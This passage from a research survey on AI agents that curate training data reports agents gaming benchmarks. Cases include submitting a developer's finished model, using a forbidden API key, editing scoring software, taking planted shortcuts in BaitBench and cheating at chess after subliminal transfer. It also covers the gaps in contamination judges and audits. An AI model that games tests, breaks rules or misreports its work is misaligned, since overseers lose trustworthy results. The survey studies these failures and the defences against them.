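Agents also broke rules unrelated to test questions. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use the OpenAI key to generate data, but it did so at about hour seven. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could read. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent running in Codex edited the scoring software to raise its score.

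Opus 4.6 had the most contamination flags, 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence for that is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as high with no flags. Kimi K2.5, a much less capable agent, cheated on four benchmarks in 28 runs, so its rate was at least as high as Opus 4.6's one in seven.

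They also suggest that agents may choose when to cheat, because Opus 4.6 never contaminated the data for SmolLM3, one of the four target models. If the 12 flags had fallen on runs at random, at least one target model would still have had none about 9% of the time.

### The judge and the penalty

GPT-5.1 Codex judged each run by reading its code, and gave separate verdicts on contamination and the use of forbidden models. Its instructions are inconsistent about doubtful cases. They list data of unclear origin as forbidden, but also tell the judge to report no contamination if the arguments against contamination are stronger.

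Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may flag honest runs and miss dishonest ones, but they do not measure how often. The judge seems most likely to miss contamination inside a downloaded dataset, since the code may show only the dataset's name. The true count could therefore be higher or lower than the 23 flags.

A flagged run receives the score of the untrained model, which removes the benefit of cheating but adds no further penalty. An agent whose honest attempts have all failed would get about the same score anyway, so it has little to lose by breaking the rules. Kimi K2.5 was in that position when it submitted the finished model.

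### Later results on the same benchmark

The PostTrainBench team released version 1.1 in July 2026 and described it as hardened against reward hacking. Gao and colleagues list official scores for this version of 33.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.0 for Kimi K3, 28.6 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 27.2 for GPT-5.5. They also ran several agents themselves with added workflow instructions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.4. They do not report how many runs were invalid, so the higher scores do not show whether newer agents cheat less.

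Some of the later gains came from a shortcut that the rules allow. In 10 of its 28 runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a larger model on the same machine write training answers, mostly for health advice and creative writing. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. Gao and colleagues caution that using the larger model this way may raise scores through a relatively simple strategy. The small model may really improve, but the result is weaker evidence of the agent's skill at research.

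### Shortcuts planted in BaitBench

Whereas nobody knows in advance which shortcuts an agent will find in PostTrainBench, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted known shortcuts in three artificial prediction tasks. Agents received a table of training rows and a table of public test rows, and had to write a program that scored well on the public test. A hidden test without the shortcut showed whether the program would work on new data.

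In the first task, several rows came from the same source, such as one user or device. The value y to predict was

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the row's 50 features, β·x is a pattern that the agent could learn, and b is an offset specific to the source. Each source had four training rows and one public test row. An agent could therefore predict the test row by averaging the four known values, which include the offset. The hidden test had only new sources, whose offsets nobody could know.

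This shortcut could nearly double the share of variance in y that a model explained. The learnable pattern accounted for 40% of that variance, the offset for 40% and noise for 20%, so a model that didn't use the shortcut could explain at most 40%. Predicting with the average of four rows leaves only the noise in the test row (20%) and the noise remaining in the average (5%) unexplained, so it explains about 75%.

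In the second task, the training data contained four near-copies of each public test row, with the same value to predict. In the third, the labels were random coin flips, so an honest agent would get 50% accuracy and report that there was nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents 180 runs each. Half of the runs included an extra rule against keeping any improvement that depended on leakage, duplicates or overlapping sources. Two judge models then decided whether each submitted program exploited a shortcut.

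| Agent | Shortcut taken, no extra rule | Shortcut taken, extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate of 57.1% does not measure deliberate cheating. Agents without the extra rule were told to get the lowest possible error, and their instructions did not forbid using the source's identity. An agent could also predict from the most similar training rows, which is a standard method, without noticing the duplicates. The judges were told to count such cases if the program did much worse on the hidden test. The 54.0% rate is stronger evidence of rule-breaking because those agents had been explicitly warned about the shortcuts.

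Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with random labels. The last figure understates the rule-breaking, because agents often used the test labels to compare their models. The instructions prohibited this, but the judges counted it only if the final program exploited the labels. Larger datasets lowered the overall rate from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, though not in the task with shared sources. Kimi K2.5's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

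Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid did not make them less likely to take the shortcut. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, agents took it in 56.3% of runs with this requirement and 55.6% without it. They did become more likely to openly call the method invalid, though they still submitted it. Among runs where the agent took the shortcut, the share with such an admission was 9.7% without the requirement and 26.5% with it.

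The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third from another model family gave a similar overall rate. People also labeled 31 runs, chosen mainly because they were difficult. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases with clear verdicts. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary runs, but agreement between models does not prove that.

Prasad and colleagues also ran PostTrainBench a few times. When they removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating, Claude cheated in four of five runs on HumanEval, with scores of 70% to 99%. It did not cheat in any of four runs with the rules in place. The runs differed in length and target model, but the result suggests that explicit bans help, even though they are not enough.

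### How contamination checks work

The simplest checks are the two in Curation-Bench's audit, one for exact copies and one for overlapping eight-word sequences.

Suppose a test includes this question: "Maria has 84 stickers. She gives a quarter of them to her brother and then buys 15 more. How many stickers does she have now?" If a training example is identical except that the name is Ana, the exact check misses it, but the overlap check finds it because 17 of the 18 eight-word sequences are the same.

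Another training example might read: "After handing 25% of his 84 marbles to a friend, Tom picks up another 15 at the shop. What is his new total?" The calculation and the answer, 78, are the same, but the two questions share no two consecutive words, and both checks pass the example.

Finding this example requires comparing meanings. Software can represent each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and a judge model can then read the closest pairs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the report on two open NVIDIA models, describes a process that makes a shortlist and passes it to a judge, which separates contamination, such as a paraphrase or a leaked answer, from harmless similarity in style.

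The shortlist is necessary because there are too many possible pairs to check them all. The reported percentages imply about 23 million training examples and 30,000 test questions, or roughly 700 billion pairs. The process removed 20,671 examples, only 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6.0% of the test questions and affected 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

What counts as contamination is partly a matter of judgment. If Tom started with 60 marbles, the example would have a different answer and look like ordinary practice. But NVIDIA's judge can also flag an example for leaking a solution method, so a new problem that follows the same unusual steps might count as contamination.

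An outsider who has only the finished model cannot search its training data, so *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tests for contamination by examining the model's responses. On several open models, the test had an AUC of about 0.96 to 0.97, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen dataset used in pretraining above a randomly chosen one that was not. Later fine-tuning mostly left the signal intact. The method was unreliable for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and its results for other commercial models are exploratory because their training data is secret.

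Even proven contamination does not show how much of a score comes from memorization. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that larger models memorized more of the leaked material in supervised fine-tuning, but gained more general ability from it when trained with GRPO. Nearly all agents in PostTrainBench relied on supervised fine-tuning, so memorization is the greater concern there.

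### Prevention and detection

The surest way to stop an agent from copying test questions is to give it no access to them. A sealed evaluation service can receive the trained model, run the test elsewhere and return only a score. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked without access to the test examples. In PostTrainBench, such a service could also have held the OpenAI key so that agents could not misuse it. In BaitBench, deleting the test labels from the agents' files would have enforced a rule that many agents ignored.

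Training can also run on a controlled service, as in RSIBench-Data, so that an agent can't submit a finished model in place of the one it should train. Gao and colleagues downloaded suitable datasets in advance for their PostTrainBench runs, which they say helps prevent invalid strategies. The agents still had general network access, so the downloads reduced the need to cheat but didn't make cheating impossible.

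Such restrictions need not make agents less useful. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the agents' environment cut the rate of exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of completed tasks.

Blocking access to the test questions works less well for public benchmarks, because the agent's model may have seen the questions during training and could reproduce them when it writes new examples. A sealed scoring service with unpublished questions avoids this as long as the questions stay secret. The agent can still overfit to them if it can request scores repeatedly.

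Text comparisons, judges and hidden tests only detect a problem. If a text comparison runs before training, as in Curation-Bench, the harness can reject the data, but only if the comparison catches the problem. A hidden test can show that a gain is false without showing which example caused it. In BaitBench, the median increase in error from the public to the hidden test was 1.005 for programs that exploited a shortcut and 0.012 for the others.

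A judge also needs records that show what the agent used. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that handle more than text, distinguishes between material that was available to an agent, material it opened and material it used in a forbidden way, so an agent is not penalized just for having a test file on its machine. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, as in PostTrainBench. But the reported audit covers only one run per benchmark, while the final scores average three, so violations in the other two could go unnoticed.

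## Bias and traits passed from the agent to the trained model

A curating agent that follows every rule can still change the target model in unintended ways. Its filter may remove one group's writing more often than another's. When it judges examples, it may favor text that resembles its own. If it also writes examples, the target model may pick up the agent's traits, including some that no reader could detect in the text. Average test scores are unlikely to show these changes, because few tests measure which groups' language a model no longer understands.

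### What a filter removes

Every quality filter depends on someone's idea of good text. For GPT-3's classifier, the reference texts included Wikipedia pages and books. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined that filter using articles from American high school newspapers, which it linked to demographic data through ZIP codes and counties. It argues that such filtering always involves a value judgment, though developers often treat it as neutral. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) adds that the reference texts may favor some dialects and groups over others.

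The evidence on dialects is clearest for simple filters. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), the banned-word list used to filter C4 removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language, which is also underrepresented in recent open pretraining collections. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that safety filters flag text by or about minority groups as harmful more often than other text.

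Filters can also remove topics and communities. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on web pages where people describe themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites this work as evidence that quality filters often exclude whole communities and subjects. The review adds that dialects get lost because language-identification software is unreliable on them and because filters that keep predictable text reject writing unlike the text they learned from.

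Most of this research concerns word lists and small classifiers, so the size of the effect for a language-model judge is uncertain. But we have no reason to assume that such a judge is neutral. For example, rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can shift the grades behind FineWeb-Edu.

Even a modest difference in rejection rates has a large effect on a small group. Suppose 5% of a pool of 10,000 good examples are in a dialect, and a filter rejects 40% of the dialect examples and 10% of the others.

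| Stage | Dialect examples | Other examples | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| After one pass | 300 | 8,550 | 3.4% |
| After a second, independent pass | 180 | 7,695 | 2.3% |

The filter rejects 11.5% of all the sound examples, so a developer who checks only the overall error rate will see almost nothing wrong.

A second pass through a classifier that always gives the same text the same score removes nothing more, because every remaining example has already passed. A language-model judge can give the same text a different verdict, so a second pass will remove some of the remaining examples. The table shows the extreme case, in which the second verdict is independent of the first. The same loss occurs if a model trained on the filtered data writes new examples in the same proportions and the filter then checks them. In both cases, each pass multiplies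 the ratio of dialect to other text by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

Developers could skip quality filters. The survey names several collections built without one, including RefinedWeb, whose team put more computing into removing duplicates. It also calls the value of quality filtering an open question, but filtering for educational value clearly raised test scores in FineWeb-Edu. Developers who want those gains need to know how much the filter removes from each group.

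### Do judges prefer their own text?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than the text deserves. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested for it with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practicing doctors had submitted to a medical platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without their authors' names. For each answer, the team calculated

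D = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

A model's bias toward its own answer is the average rank other judges give the answer minus the rank the model gives it. If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so judges apparently favor their own text even without being told who wrote it.

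This design deals with the most obvious objection, that the preferred answers may simply be better. Everyone would rank a better answer higher, so D would stay at zero. But a model may also rank its own answer highly because it relies on the same learned information when it judges as when it writes. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe during pregnancy, it will write that in its answer and then approve the answer. This may not count as self-preference, but it is just as harmful in a data filter, because the judge lets its own mistakes through.

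Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Judges are unreliable on questions they cannot answer themselves, so they may pick their own wrong answers by guessing. The researchers measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer when it was worse than a rival's. They then repeated the measurement, replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

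They repeated four earlier studies with this correction. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, but the abstract's use of the same figure is hard to reconcile with this. The individual results, which are for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval (a set of open-ended requests), are more informative.

| Size of the judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
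|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose the worse answer about half the time, whoever had written it, so they were probably guessing. Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a higher share of those mistakes favored their own text. Curating agents usually run on much larger models than these, so if the trend continues, the objection applies least to them.

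Other evidence suggests that self-preference is not universal. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, although the judges differed considerably from one another. Before this adjustment, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections above those of other models by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

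A judge may also favor answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from those families, but never their own. On a simple measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), mostly because Qwen's answers were better. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points. The average over the four families was 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when they controlled for human judgments of quality.

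Judges probably favored answers from related models because the text was more familiar to them. On average, a judge gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave a token from another family. Accounting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though this correlation does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

When an agent builds a training set by picking the better of two answers, a bias of 6.7 points means that about seven percentage points more of the text will come from the judge's own model family than if the other families had judged. The effect on one dataset is small, but it is always in the same direction.

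### Preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge's bias toward text that it or a related model wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied how judges evaluate models trained on such text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the answers of these *student models*.

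If a judge favors the student that learned from its own text, that student's win rate should depend on who is judging. For the student of model i, let W(i,i) be its win rate with i as judge and W(i,j) its win rate with j as judge. Its relative advantage with its own teacher is

(W(i,i) − A) / A, where A is the average of W(i,i) and W(i,j)

The *preference leakage score* averages this advantage over the two students. The average score for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, which means roughly that each student won 62% of the comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. Both judges compared the same two students, so a real difference in quality cannot explain the gap, but the score does not show which judge was more accurate.

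Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the model that wrote the data and the judge.

| Relationship of the data's author to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's text, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's text, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
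| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows matter most for curation, because the preference passed through two rounds of training with little loss. A developer could buy data written by a model that looks unrelated to the judge but was trained on the judge's output. Leakage also rose with the share of model-written text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

Students of GPT-4o and Llama had scores close to zero, between −0.1% and 1.7%. But the score only measures disagreement between two judges, so it would also be near zero if GPT-4o and Llama had the same preferences. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

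Style seems to be one of the main causes of the leakage. In 82.4% of cases, a small classifier could tell which of the three student models had written an answer, although the judges recognized their own students at about the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the leakage score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

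A developer who uses one model to write the data, filter it and grade the result may be measuring how well the target model has learned that model's style. Grading with a second model can help check for this. In Kulikov and colleagues' legal experiment, where Kimi had several of these roles, the improvement was at least as large with GPT-5 as the grader, so a bias toward Kimi's own style probably does not explain the improvement.

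### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A reader could in principle detect a style or dialect in training data, but in July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which traits pass between models through text that contains no visible trace of them. In their best-known experiment, a model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model trained on these lists developed that preference too. Harmful behavior also passed between models this way, and the effect appeared with computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

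van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on open models and reused the original code. The procedure is simple:

1. Researchers give a *teacher* a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers and collect 30,000 answers.
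3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on these numbers, without the hidden instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and compare it with a second student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no instruction.

In a test with politicians, a Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. To check whether the numbers in the animal experiment looked unusual, the team trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher instructed to love pandas from those of a teacher with no instruction. It did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53.

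Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and a few animals became less popular after training. Transfer was weaker when the teacher continued chess openings. It was also weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

### Why the trait passes only to a related model

The teacher and student normally need to come from the same base model for a trait to pass between them. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, for example, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation.

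As a language model processes a text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list that researchers add to these activations to push the model toward some behavior. Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a vector. They estimate this vector as

v = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

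where h is the model's activations.

The vector makes the model speak fondly of cats, but it also slightly changes the probability of every other token, including digits. If the student is identical to the teacher's underlying model, learning to add the same vector helps it predict the teacher's numbers and also makes it speak fondly of cats. A different model's activations represent things differently, so a change that helps it predict the numbers need not involve cats.

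Several experiments support this account. During training, the student's activations changed in a direction steadily more similar to the teacher's vector. The trait hardly passed to the student when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, but it did pass when they added the vector to a teacher with no instruction. Traits that a steering vector could not produce, such as a love of giraffes in Qwen, did not transfer. An OLMo vector made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

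Blank and colleagues' explanation is probably incomplete. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A student model trained on these answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. The best single steering vector the team could find reached only 48.8%, and it produced no correct counts when the number lay outside the range it had been tuned on. The student was correct 11.1% of the time on those numbers.

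### How far the effect reaches

Dubiński and colleagues also transferred more worrying behavior. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number lists, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

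These two figures do not apply directly to ordinary data curation, where the agent usually passes on only text. Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the text alone. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of this skill, but one trained on the text alone learned only to answer in the right format. The letter-counting result is more relevant to curation because that student was trained only on ordinary text.

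Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the trait passed to the student when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with this kind of limited training. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' LoRA experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights and depended on the prompt. A Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

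Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on behavior. However, a trait that appears only with the right prompt is also easy to miss in a test. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on one trait's data can also shift other traits. A developer who tests only for the expected trait may therefore miss a change.

In nearly all the experiments in earlier sections, the agent and the target model came from different families, so subliminal learning is unlikely to have affected the results. For instance, Claude, GPT and Kimi prepared data for small Qwen models. The risk is greater when a developer has a model write training data for another version of itself. A different base model protects only against hidden traits, however. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4o's style passed easily to Mistral.

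### Loss of diversity

Model-written text can change a trained model even if the model that wrote it has no particular bias, because rare content tends to disappear. Suppose one example in 1,000 mentions a rare custom, and a model learns this rate perfectly and writes 1,000 new examples. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the custom. If the next model is trained only on those examples, the custom is permanently lost.

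According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), papers from 2024 proved that if each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output, variety shrinks toward zero, however large the model is. Researchers call this *model collapse*. The 2026 paper also describes the loss of rare material as the erasure of cultures, languages and groups that already had little data.

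Other researchers replied that nobody trains models this way, because developers keep their old data and add to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews the dispute. In 2024, researchers proved for a simple linear model that test error stops growing if the original data stays in the pool. Others found that collapse persists even in mixtures of real and model-written data, or argued that keeping old data only delays it. The argument for a delay is that the original data becomes a smaller share of the pool over time. In the example, if every generation adds 1,000 new examples to the original 1,000, the originals make up half of the pool after one generation but only a tenth after nine.

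Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions ranging from any increase in error, through the loss of rare cases, to the loss of all variety. Keeping the original data can prevent runaway error, but the model may still be somewhat worse on rare cases than one trained on human text alone. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) accepts that the most dramatic results often come from unrealistic experiments, but argues that the milder losses will mainly hurt communities with little data, because generated text can easily outweigh what they have.

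*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of model-written data can cause some collapse, and describes work showing that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Most curation loops in earlier sections restart every round from the same model, so they involve only one generation of model-written text and provide little evidence about collapse. Multiple generations build up across the industry when models trained on agent-written data write or select the data for their successors.

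### Remedies

The simplest changes to a judge do little to reduce its bias. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already labeled, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred that answer than wrongly rejected it.

| Method | Bias in GPT-4's errors (points) |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.8 |
| Changed prompt | 18.3 |
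| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration with separate held-out data | 7.3 |

Only the last method made a large difference. It needs extra data to estimate the bias, and Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. Step-by-step reasoning did not help much in Roytburg and colleagues' tests either, and the bias persisted with and without a rubric in Ansari and colleagues' study.

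It is probably easier to choose a different judge. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using a judge from a different series in the same family, instead of the same model, cut the leakage score from 23.6% to 2.8%. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families. Awuni and colleagues found that an unbalanced panel changed 18.5% of the verdicts, so the mix of families matters. They also showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, because judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the order changed. Counting these reversals as ties removes the effect of order but can hide a real preference.

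The training method also affects leakage. When the students were trained with direct preference optimization, which used GPT-4o's and Gemini's choices between two answers instead of text the two models had written, the leakage score was 5.2%. This method still passes on some of the judge's preferences.

To check for unequal removal, a developer can use the test from *Data Caricatures*, which gave filters equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in white mainstream English and compared the scores. If the rejection rates differ, the developer can lower the threshold for the dialect or give the surviving examples more weight. In the earlier example, counting each of the 300 survivors one and a half times would restore the 5% share. This would not recover whatever was distinctive about the 200 examples that the filter removed. None of the studies here tests how well a model trained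 on such a set handles the dialect.

Checking the text for forbidden content does not stop subliminal learning, since the numbers in those experiments had already passed such a check. The best-supported protection is to write the data with an agent whose base model differs from the target's. Training all of the target model's weights also prevented the effect in Nief and colleagues' tests, though it takes more computing than LoRA. They also cite work that removed the effect by training only on tokens for which the student and teacher would have made the same prediction. This requires access to both models' predictions, which a developer who buys finished data will not have.

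## Records and audits of the agent's decisions

People who buy a dataset, regulate a model or try to repeat an experiment usually did not watch the agent work, so they depend on what the harness saved to find out why an example is in the training set. If it saved only the final dataset, they may see that an answer is wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the source or came from a rewrite, or whether a filter should have caught it.

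### What a record has to contain

An outsider auditing a training example needs to know where it came from, how its text changed, and which rule or verdict let it into the training set. To reconstruct the decision, the outsider also needs the exact versions of the models and prompts, and the score that led the agent to adopt the rule.

*IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on training a model for industrial procurement, gives a detailed example of what these records can include. For a text that a model corrected, it lists the suspected errors, the model's confidence in each, the threshold for sending a text to correction, the search results behind the correction, and a *diff* marking every change between the old and new versions. For a new question, it lists the eight trial answers, their raw scores and any scores left out of the average. The team reports that it had not linked its own examples to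 these records or recovered the old prompts. Such records are easy to save during the work but may be impossible to recreate later.

### One rewritten example

Suppose an agent is working on the rewriting task in Curation-Bench, and the trained model keeps misreading prices in photographs. The record of one example might look like this (all details are invented).

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
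| Source | LLaVA-665K, row 412,077, a photograph of a market stall |
| Original text | Question about the price of the apples, with the answer "2" |
| Evidence for the rule | Round 3 scored 33.4, and 6 of the 15 wrong answers the agent read were misread prices |
| Selection rule | Round 4 script, which picks photographs with questions about prices |
| Rewrite | Qwen3.5-9B, with its version, prompt and settings; the new answer is "$2.49 a pound" |
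| Checks | Contamination audit passed; the agent read eight rewritten examples, but not this one |
| Use | Part of the round 4 dataset, which scored 33.9, so the agent kept the rule |

An auditor opens the photograph and sees that the apples cost $2.99. The original answer was incomplete, but Qwen introduced the wrong number of cents. The rewrite entry lets the auditor find every other example that Qwen rewrote with the same prompt and check those prices too. Without it, the auditor would have to search all 10,000 examples for similar mistakes.

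The record also shows why the agent kept the rule, but not whether this example helped. The score of 33.9 is for the whole dataset, and it could have risen by half a point despite the wrong price.

Kang and colleagues let the rewriting agent respond to general patterns in the model's mistakes, but prohibited it from copying or paraphrasing particular test questions. The automatic audit can miss a paraphrase, but an auditor who has the list of failures the agent had just read can compare those test questions with the examples the agent rewrote next.

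### What Curation-Bench and AgentWorld save

For every round, Curation-Bench saves the agent's script, the *manifest* (a list of the chosen examples), the audit result, the training output, the scores and the agent's notes. It files them under a *commit hash*, an identifier computed from the contents of the saved files. If anyone changes a file later, the hash no longer matches. The hash cannot show that a note was accurate when it was saved, and it protects against tampering only if someone outside the project has a copy of it.

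When the harness accepts a dataset, it archives the dataset and cancels any earlier training result for that round, so a score cannot be attached to the wrong data. The rewriting sessions also log a recipe describing which examples the agent targeted and how it changed them. Kang and colleagues say these records let people identify, correct or withdraw individual rounds.

The released manifests list positions in public datasets. Readers can use them to recover a selection as long as the public dataset stays available and unchanged, but they can't recover rewritten examples this way because the new text isn't in the public dataset.

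*AgentWorld* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps records for reinforcement learning. It sits between working agents, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the program that trains the target model. Each time an agent calls its language model, AgentWorld saves the input and output as one step of a trajectory. Attempts at the same task share a prompt identifier, and each has its own trajectory identifier. The system releases a task's trajectories for training only when all planned attempts are complete, and it keeps the failed ones.

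A dashboard shows each trajectory's source, reward and status, and whether the training program has used it. It also shows the *policy version*, the version of the target model that produced the step. The model changes throughout reinforcement learning, so a trajectory from an early version may no longer resemble what the model does now.

| | Curation-Bench | AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the record | One round of curation | One call to the model |
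| Origin of the data | Positions in a public dataset | Source, prompt and trajectory identifiers |
| Basis for admission | Script and audit result | Completion status and any review |
| Version | Commit hash | Policy version |
| Later use | Training output and test scores | Whether the training program used it |

AgentWorld is better at showing what happened to a single trajectory, and Curation-Bench at showing why a dataset has the composition it has. Neither covers everything in the invented record. For agents that connect through its proxy, AgentWorld records only what passes between the agent and the language model, so it misses the result of any test that the agent runs but doesn't send back to the model. The AgentWorld paper mentions review by people or software before training, but doesn't describe where a reviewer would record the reason for removing something.

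Reinforcement learning through AgentWorld raised a small Qwen model's success rate on 100 held-out software tasks from 5% to between 13% and 16%. This shows that the data reaches the training program in a usable form. The experiments did not test whether the system is useful for audits, for example by checking whether an auditor could find a planted fault.

### Repeating a result and repeating a decision

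With the saved script, its random seed and the original pool, an outsider can rebuild the training set, retrain the model and check whether the score is similar. The seed is needed because many scripts choose examples at random within each source. In one of Kang and colleagues' sessions, the agent reran a selection with the same proportions but a different seed, and the score fell from 33.12 to 32.32. If a script calls a language model to grade or rewrite examples, the harness also has to save the model's outputs, because a second call may return something different.

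Repeating a decision means giving the agent the same task again, and it may well choose differently. Under the scaffold that required a published method, the final results of Claude Code sessions with identical instructions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, two sessions of the same agent shared only about a quarter of their datasets.

Some of this comes from randomness in the agent's model, and some from the scores it reacts to. In the Claude Code session described earlier, the agent kept its final selection because it led by 0.04 points, a difference that a slightly different training run could have reversed. A similar reversal in an earlier round could have changed everything the agent tried next.

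Someone who wants to use the dataset only needs to repeat the result, but judging whether the agent can be trusted with the next dataset requires several new sessions, including those that go badly. Neither kind of repetition shows why the agent made its original choice. To find that out, an auditor needs the files, scores and messages the agent had at the time. These records matter even more if the model's provider has since withdrawn the model.

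### The agent's own explanation

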